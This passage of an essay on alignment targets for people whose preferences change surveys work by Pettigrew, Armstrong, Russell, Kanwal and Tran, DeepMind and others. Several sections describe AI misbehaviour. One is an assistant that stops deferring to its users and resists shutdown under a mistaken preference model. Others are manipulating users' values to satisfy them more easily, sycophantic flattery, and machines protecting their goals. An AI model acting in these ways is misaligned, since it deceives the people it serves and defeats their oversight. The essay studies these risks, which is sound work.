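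Pettigrew accepts that the rule's result can depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. In his example, a man is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If the only outcomes are becoming her parent or not, adopting wins by 2 to 1. If he distinguishes between an introverted Sophie and an extroverted one, adopting scores 0 and loses. This calculation oddly holds the chance of an introverted daughter at 50%, even in cases where the father will later find evidence that lowers it to 25%. If his present probabilities account for what that evidence would show, adopting scores 2 under both descriptions.

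An AI that used the rule would need predictions of a person's values under each option, a set of weights, and a common scale for all her selves. It could also raise an option's score by changing her values. If it could make Aneri love police work enough to score it at 20, the rule would favor police work even with equal weights.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein has applied the same rule to an AI's own goals. Omohundro's chess robot could accept learning to value checkers if it also gave weight to its future goals. But it might then adopt whatever goals were easiest to satisfy. One of Goldstein's remedies is to penalise choosing goals for that reason.

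### One utility function from many small preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants, has proposed looking at how the person pictures the world. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone who is going to see a film and would like a friend to come. She compares two imagined evenings that differ only in whether the friend is there. Armstrong calls the result a partial preference because the comparison leaves out nearly everything else in the world.

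His AI would collect a huge number of partial preferences and combine them into one utility function. By default, it adds up preferences about the world, such as a wish for the economy to grow. It is more cautious with preferences about the kind of person one wants to be, so that none of them loses too much. Suppose a woman wants to be honest and loyal. One plan scores 10 for honesty and 0 for loyalty, and another scores 4 for each. Simple addition favours the first plan by 10 to 8, but a rule that protects the lower score favours the second.

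A person's meta-preferences can change how much each of her preferences counts. If her wish for status has a weight of 6 and her wish to be generous has a weight of 4, a strong desire to become more generous might raise the 4 to 8. Meta-preferences can also override the default rules for combining preferences. Armstrong includes those defaults so that the process always produces an answer, even for someone who has never thought about how to combine her preferences.

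He doesn't claim there is one correct way to do this. People's preferences conflict, and they can depend on the order in which people receive information, so any method has to make a lot of choices. He wants a result that is good enough and that wouldn't become disastrous if the method changed slightly. After working through a simplified case in *Full toy model for preference learning*, he suspected there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the one he had proposed.

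Armstrong is also wary of methods that keep revising a person's values until the revised values give her no reason to change them further. The final values could end up arbitrarily far from her original ones, because such a method only requires them to be consistent with each other. He wants them to be consistent and still close to her starting preferences, except for those based on false beliefs.

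A partial preference may give too little guidance in unfamiliar cases, however. One reader of the proposal valued the existence of happy minds but had no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained one. Armstrong agreed that machine learning couldn't yet solve this problem. His design also limits how much the target can change. A person's meta-preferences shape the utility function while the AI is building it, but the function represents her at roughly one moment. Armstrong chose a utility function partly because it is likely to stay the same when an AI modifies itself.

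### An assistant that is unsure what people want

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. Its estimate of the target therefore changes, and its uncertainty gives it a reason to let people correct it.

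Russell illustrates this with an assistant that is considering booking its owner into an expensive hotel. As far as the assistant knows, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it books without asking, the expected value is +10. If it lets her decide, there is a 60% chance that she will want the room, which would then be worth 30 on average. Otherwise she stops it and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. In general, if U is the unknown value of an action and E stands for an expected value,

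E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of letting her decide, and the right side is the value of the assistant's best choice without her. The two are equal if the assistant already knows whether the booking would be good for her. For example, if the possible values ran from 5 to 15, the assistant would gain nothing by asking.

The calculation assumes that she knows what is good for her. Unwanted bookings contribute an average of −8, so if she made the wrong decision 40% of the time, letting her decide would be worth 0.6 × 18 + 0.4 × (−8) = 7.6, and the assistant would do better to book the room itself. In a 2018 paper, Ryan Carey showed that an assistant can also stop deferring to people if its designers have given it a mistaken model of those people's preferences. It may become certain of a wrong conclusion about what they want and have no incentive to let anyone switch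 it off.

Russell knew that people's preferences change and that changing them might be easier for a machine than satisfying them. Making the machine uncertain about those preferences doesn't prevent it from changing them. An assistant could be unsure whether Diana wants to exercise and keep asking her, but her answers would still depend on whether it had already persuaded her to get off the couch. The design also needs a rule for inferring preferences from behaviour, so the problem of the tea drinker remains.

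### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that preferences should be the target at all. They argue that a preference ranking leaves out much of what people mean by their values. For example, someone may refuse to read her daughter's diary because it would be a betrayal. A ranking records that she prefers not to read it, but not what betrayal is or why looking through her daughter's locked phone might also be one.

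They also argue that people may be unable to compare some values. Suppose a woman can't rank a career in law against one in music. If she were indifferent between them, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would make her prefer law, but it doesn't. Her preferences then break the completeness axiom, so no single utility function represents them. She can still avoid being exploited, or circling between cities for ever like Omohundro's driver, by refusing any trade that would leave her with something worse than an option she has already turned down.

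Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI follow standards suited to its social role instead of preferences. The people it affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. A good tutor won't write a pupil's essay, even if the pupil badly wants her to, and a good accountant won't hide a client's income. An AI tutor could follow the same standards without knowing its pupil's whole utility function, and people could renegotiate them as schools changed. The AI would also have less to gain from changing its users' wants, because satisfying those wants wouldn't be its main measure of success.

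Negotiating standards for an AI's role works best when people already understand the role. They don't have long experience with an assistant that talks to millions of people at once and remembers them all. Somebody also has to decide who takes part in the negotiation, and people not yet born can't take part. Agreement doesn't guarantee good standards either, since many societies have had settled, detailed norms for how a servant should obey.

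### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their assistants

Two of the largest AI companies already publish standards for the role of an assistant. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a user's immediate request, the goal behind it and her long-term well-being. It accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should treat her differently if she has said she wants to improve. Anthropic warns against flattery and encouraging people to use Claude more than is good for them, but also against paternalism.

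In the late-2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its assistants to raise a concern when a conversation seems to be moving away from the user's broader goals or long-term interests, and then to respect the user's decision. They should also avoid flattering the user or weakening the user's ties with other people.

Alice asked her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later wanted fast food. OpenAI's instructions seem to favour reminding her of her earlier request and then helping her to order. That is a reasonable way to treat an adult, but it lets her present wish override the earlier request, which she made to prevent exactly this. Anthropic's guidance leaves more to Claude's judgement. Claude would have to decide which of her wishes she would endorse on reflection, and this would raise the difficulties of idealised preferences again on a small scale.

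Written standards also don't determine what training produces. OpenAI had already told its assistants not to be sycophantic, but an update still made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and the company withdrew it in April 2025. OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback from users. Its training had rewarded what people liked at the time, regardless of its published standards on their longer-term interests.

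### Limits on how an AI may change people

A designer can also set limits on how an AI changes people. In Kanwal and Tran's proposal, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, while keeping to five constraints:

- It shouldn't cause too much conflict among her immediate wants, her practical goals, her sense of who she is and her values.
- When she looks back at the end of the period, she shouldn't regret too much of what happened.
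- It shouldn't move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- It shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences, but the designers impose them whether or not the person shares them. The constraints can treat Bob and Diana differently because conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. None of Carroll and colleagues' objectives could distinguish the two cases from scores alone.

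The test of regret is weak by itself, because an AI could pass it by changing people until they approved. Pettigrew discusses the same problem with nudges, which are small changes in how someone presents a choice. If a nudge leads a person into an experience that changes her values, she may later judge the nudge legitimate only because her values changed.

Kanwal and Tran therefore rely on the limit on influence as well. They compare the person's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, such as very little intervention or, in education, a human tutor. They then add up the distance between the two over time:

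Total influence = Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T

Δ is the distance from the baseline at each step. If an AI makes someone care 1 point more about music for 100 steps, the total is 100. If it gives her a craving of 10 points that lasts for 5 steps, the total is 50. The sum counts a lasting interest as more influence than a brief obsession, although the interest may be what she hoped to get from a teacher. Kanwal and Tran also cap Δ at each step and describe this as a limit on the speed of change. But Δ measures distance, not speed, so the cap would also stop her from changing a lot over many years.

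A designer could repair the formula, but would still have to choose the baseline and the limits. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this, noting that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone is already heading towards addiction or violence.

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, sought a more general account of good and bad influence in a 2023 series of essays. She argued that some changes of value are legitimate and others aren't, and that an AI can do harm by causing illegitimate changes or by preventing legitimate ones. On her account, legitimacy depends largely on whether the person can still direct the process herself. A student who takes up an instrument can question her teacher, change her mind and leave, while a member of a cult may have lost contact with everyone who would help her do those things.

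Ammann also worried that people's values could narrow without anyone deceiving them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described how someone might buy a fitness tracker for her health and end up caring mostly about her daily step count. She chose the tracker freely and could take it off, so a test of self-direction might not catch the change. The test is more useful for spotting coercion, isolation and deception. It also doesn't require the AI to know in advance which values the person should end up with.

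### An assistant that holds its users back

Ammann's concern about preventing legitimate change also arises in a mathematical model from Google DeepMind. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) imagine that everyone has a personal assistant that records its user's values. The record lags behind the user's values, and conversations with the assistant pull her back towards the record. Meanwhile, social conditions keep changing, and she gradually adapts to them.

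Suppose conditions change at a steady rate. In the long run, she lags behind them by

(1 + α/λ) / w steps

where α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its record, λ is how quickly the record catches up with her, and w is how quickly she adapts. At the paper's default settings of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, she is 20 steps behind if the assistant has no influence. At α = 0.1 she is 40 steps behind, and at α = 0.5 she is 120 steps behind.

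She might not notice, because the record is always 1/λ = 10 steps behind her, however strong the influence. If she judges the assistant by how well it understands her, it will seem as good as ever. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. They add that a flattering assistant would make the trap harder to escape, because she would be less likely to notice when the record was out of date.

If a society's institutions also respond to what people value, assistants can slow change across the whole society. When institutions respond at the same rate as people adapt, social change proceeds at half its outside pace without influence from assistants. With their influence, it proceeds at a third of the outside pace if α = λ and a seventh if α = 5λ.

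Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening an assistant's influence when its user has fallen behind and having it update its record of her values faster. If only the influence changes, the record stays at her old values, and the assistant pulls her back toward them once its influence returns. They also use Pettigrew's terms to interpret their result: an assistant that learns only from a person's history gives all the weight to her past selves and none to her future ones.

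Tomašev and colleagues' conclusion that less influence is always better depends heavily on how they set up their model. The assistants in it can only pull people towards the past, so the model leaves out any assistant that introduces its user to a good new idea. It also assumes that one set of values fits current conditions best and that any distance from it is a loss. A woman who stayed tolerant while her society turned cruel would count as badly adapted. The researchers say that they make no ethical claim about this and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. But an assistant that followed their remedy would need someone to tell it which values were up to date.

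### AIs whose own goals change

In most of these designs, the AI learns new things about people while keeping the same overall aim. Some writers think an intelligent machine's aims could change too. Pei Wang, a computer scientist who designs general-purpose reasoning systems, argues that a system that learns from experience will form new goals as means to its original ones, and that the new goals can become independent of the originals. Allport's sailor came to love the sea in the same way. In a 2012 published exchange with Muehlhauser, Wang said that such a system's behaviour would depend heavily on its education, so designers couldn't make it safe just by choosing the right goals at the start.

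In a 2022 essay, "why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?", the blogger nostalgebraist questioned the common view that all of an advanced AI's intelligence would serve one goal that it could never reconsider. People are the best example we have of general intelligence, and they can think critically about any of their goals. Nostalgebraist saw no good reason to assume that a machine with similar abilities would be unable to do the same.

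Omohundro argues that machines will protect their goals, but his argument doesn't show that training will produce a machine with a single goal to protect. If Wang and nostalgebraist are right, a permanent goal may be harder to install than its supporters hope, whether or not people have a fixed core of preferences to copy.

Changeable goals may also change for the worse. *The alignment stability problem* points out that an AI that keeps learning may come to understand its goals differently, even if it never decides to change them. An AI with several goals might end up with only one after enough reflection and self-modification. Its author hopes that human values are a more encouraging example, since most people who lose their religion seem to go on wanting to help others. The discussion that followed was less reassuring. A commenter suggested that someone might stop wanting to help people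 after five hours' sleep instead of eight. The author described a friend who got divorced after treatment for a breathing disorder that disturbed his sleep, because he was no longer as sad and angry as when he married.

The same essay suggests that if an AI follows instructions, people could watch it for such changes and correct them. This would help, but the AI's behaviour would then depend on who gives the instructions. The essay warns of a future in which competing people each control an AI that can improve itself.

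### Whether every design has a fixed target after all

A designer who lets a target change needs a rule for changing it. If that rule can change too, a further rule has to govern the change, and so on. A supporter of fixed goals can argue that this regress has to stop at a rule that never changes, so the critics have only moved the fixed target to a higher level. Each of these designs does contain something that stays the same unless somebody redesigns the AI:

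| Design | What goes in | What the AI optimises or obeys | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew's weighted selves | Past, present and predicted utilities | Their weighted average | The averaging rule and the way of setting weights |
| Armstrong's synthesis | Partial preferences and meta-preferences | One combined utility function | The default rules and the resulting function |
| Russell's assistant | Human behaviour | Its current estimate of people's preferences | The aim of satisfying preferences and the rule for inferring them |
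| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' role standards | Agreements among the people affected | The standards for its role | The way people reach and revise agreements |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents | The company's text and users' requests | The published standards, as far as training succeeds | The company's authority to revise the text |
| Kanwal and Tran's constraints | Estimates of well-being, beliefs and preferences | Estimated well-being, within limits | The five constraints and the baseline |
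| Tomašev and colleagues' adaptive assistant | A record of the user's values and a measure of social conditions | The record, with varying influence | The formula for varying the influence |

The regress argument shows only that some rule has to be in force at any given moment. The rule could still change over time, just as the United Kingdom always has a prime minister but the person in office changes.

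Rules can also govern their own replacement. The United States Constitution contains a procedure for amending it, and Americans could use that procedure to amend the procedure itself. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that this was impossible without a higher, unwritten rule that people must obey the existing authority until it names a successor, and then obey the successor. Even if he was right, the higher rule has so little content that a country could obey it while changing from a monarchy to a republic and back.

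Any process can be described as a single unchanging rule, including one in which an AI drives Bob into conspiracy theories or loses its goals through a programming error. Carroll and colleagues did something similar with their reward function that takes in the whole history of events. A supporter of fixed goals might describe a changing target this way too, but the description can't show that people have permanent preferences or that the AI serves them.

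So the regress argument doesn't support the fixed-core view, which is a claim about people. The rules in the table don't change because a designer wrote them that way, and none of them depends on a person wanting the same things at thirty and at sixty. The argument does support a weaker claim about procedures, which is that somebody has to choose the first rule for changing the target. That choice can favour some later values over others, as Aneri's weights did, and it may be hard to reverse if Omohundro is right that machines will protect their goals.

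A supporter could still look for a shared core in how people want their values to change. Perhaps nearly everyone would object to having their values altered by drugs or lies, whatever those values are. Knowing this would help a designer, but it is a much smaller core than the original proposal needs. It rules out some ways of changing Aneri but doesn't determine which job the AI should recommend.

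Leaving every rule open to change is also dangerous. Suppose an assembly of 100 people needs 67 votes to change any rule. For convenience, 67 of them vote to lower the threshold to 51. Later, 51 members vote to expel the other 49, including some who supported the lower threshold. Every step followed the rules in force at the time, but the original assembly would never have agreed to the result. Ord's chain of approved changes works the same way, except that each change is approved through reflection instead of a vote.

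A designer who doesn't believe in a fixed core may therefore still want to make a few things unchangeable. Germany's 1949 constitution, for example, forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity. Germans had just seen how far a country's values could move in a few years.
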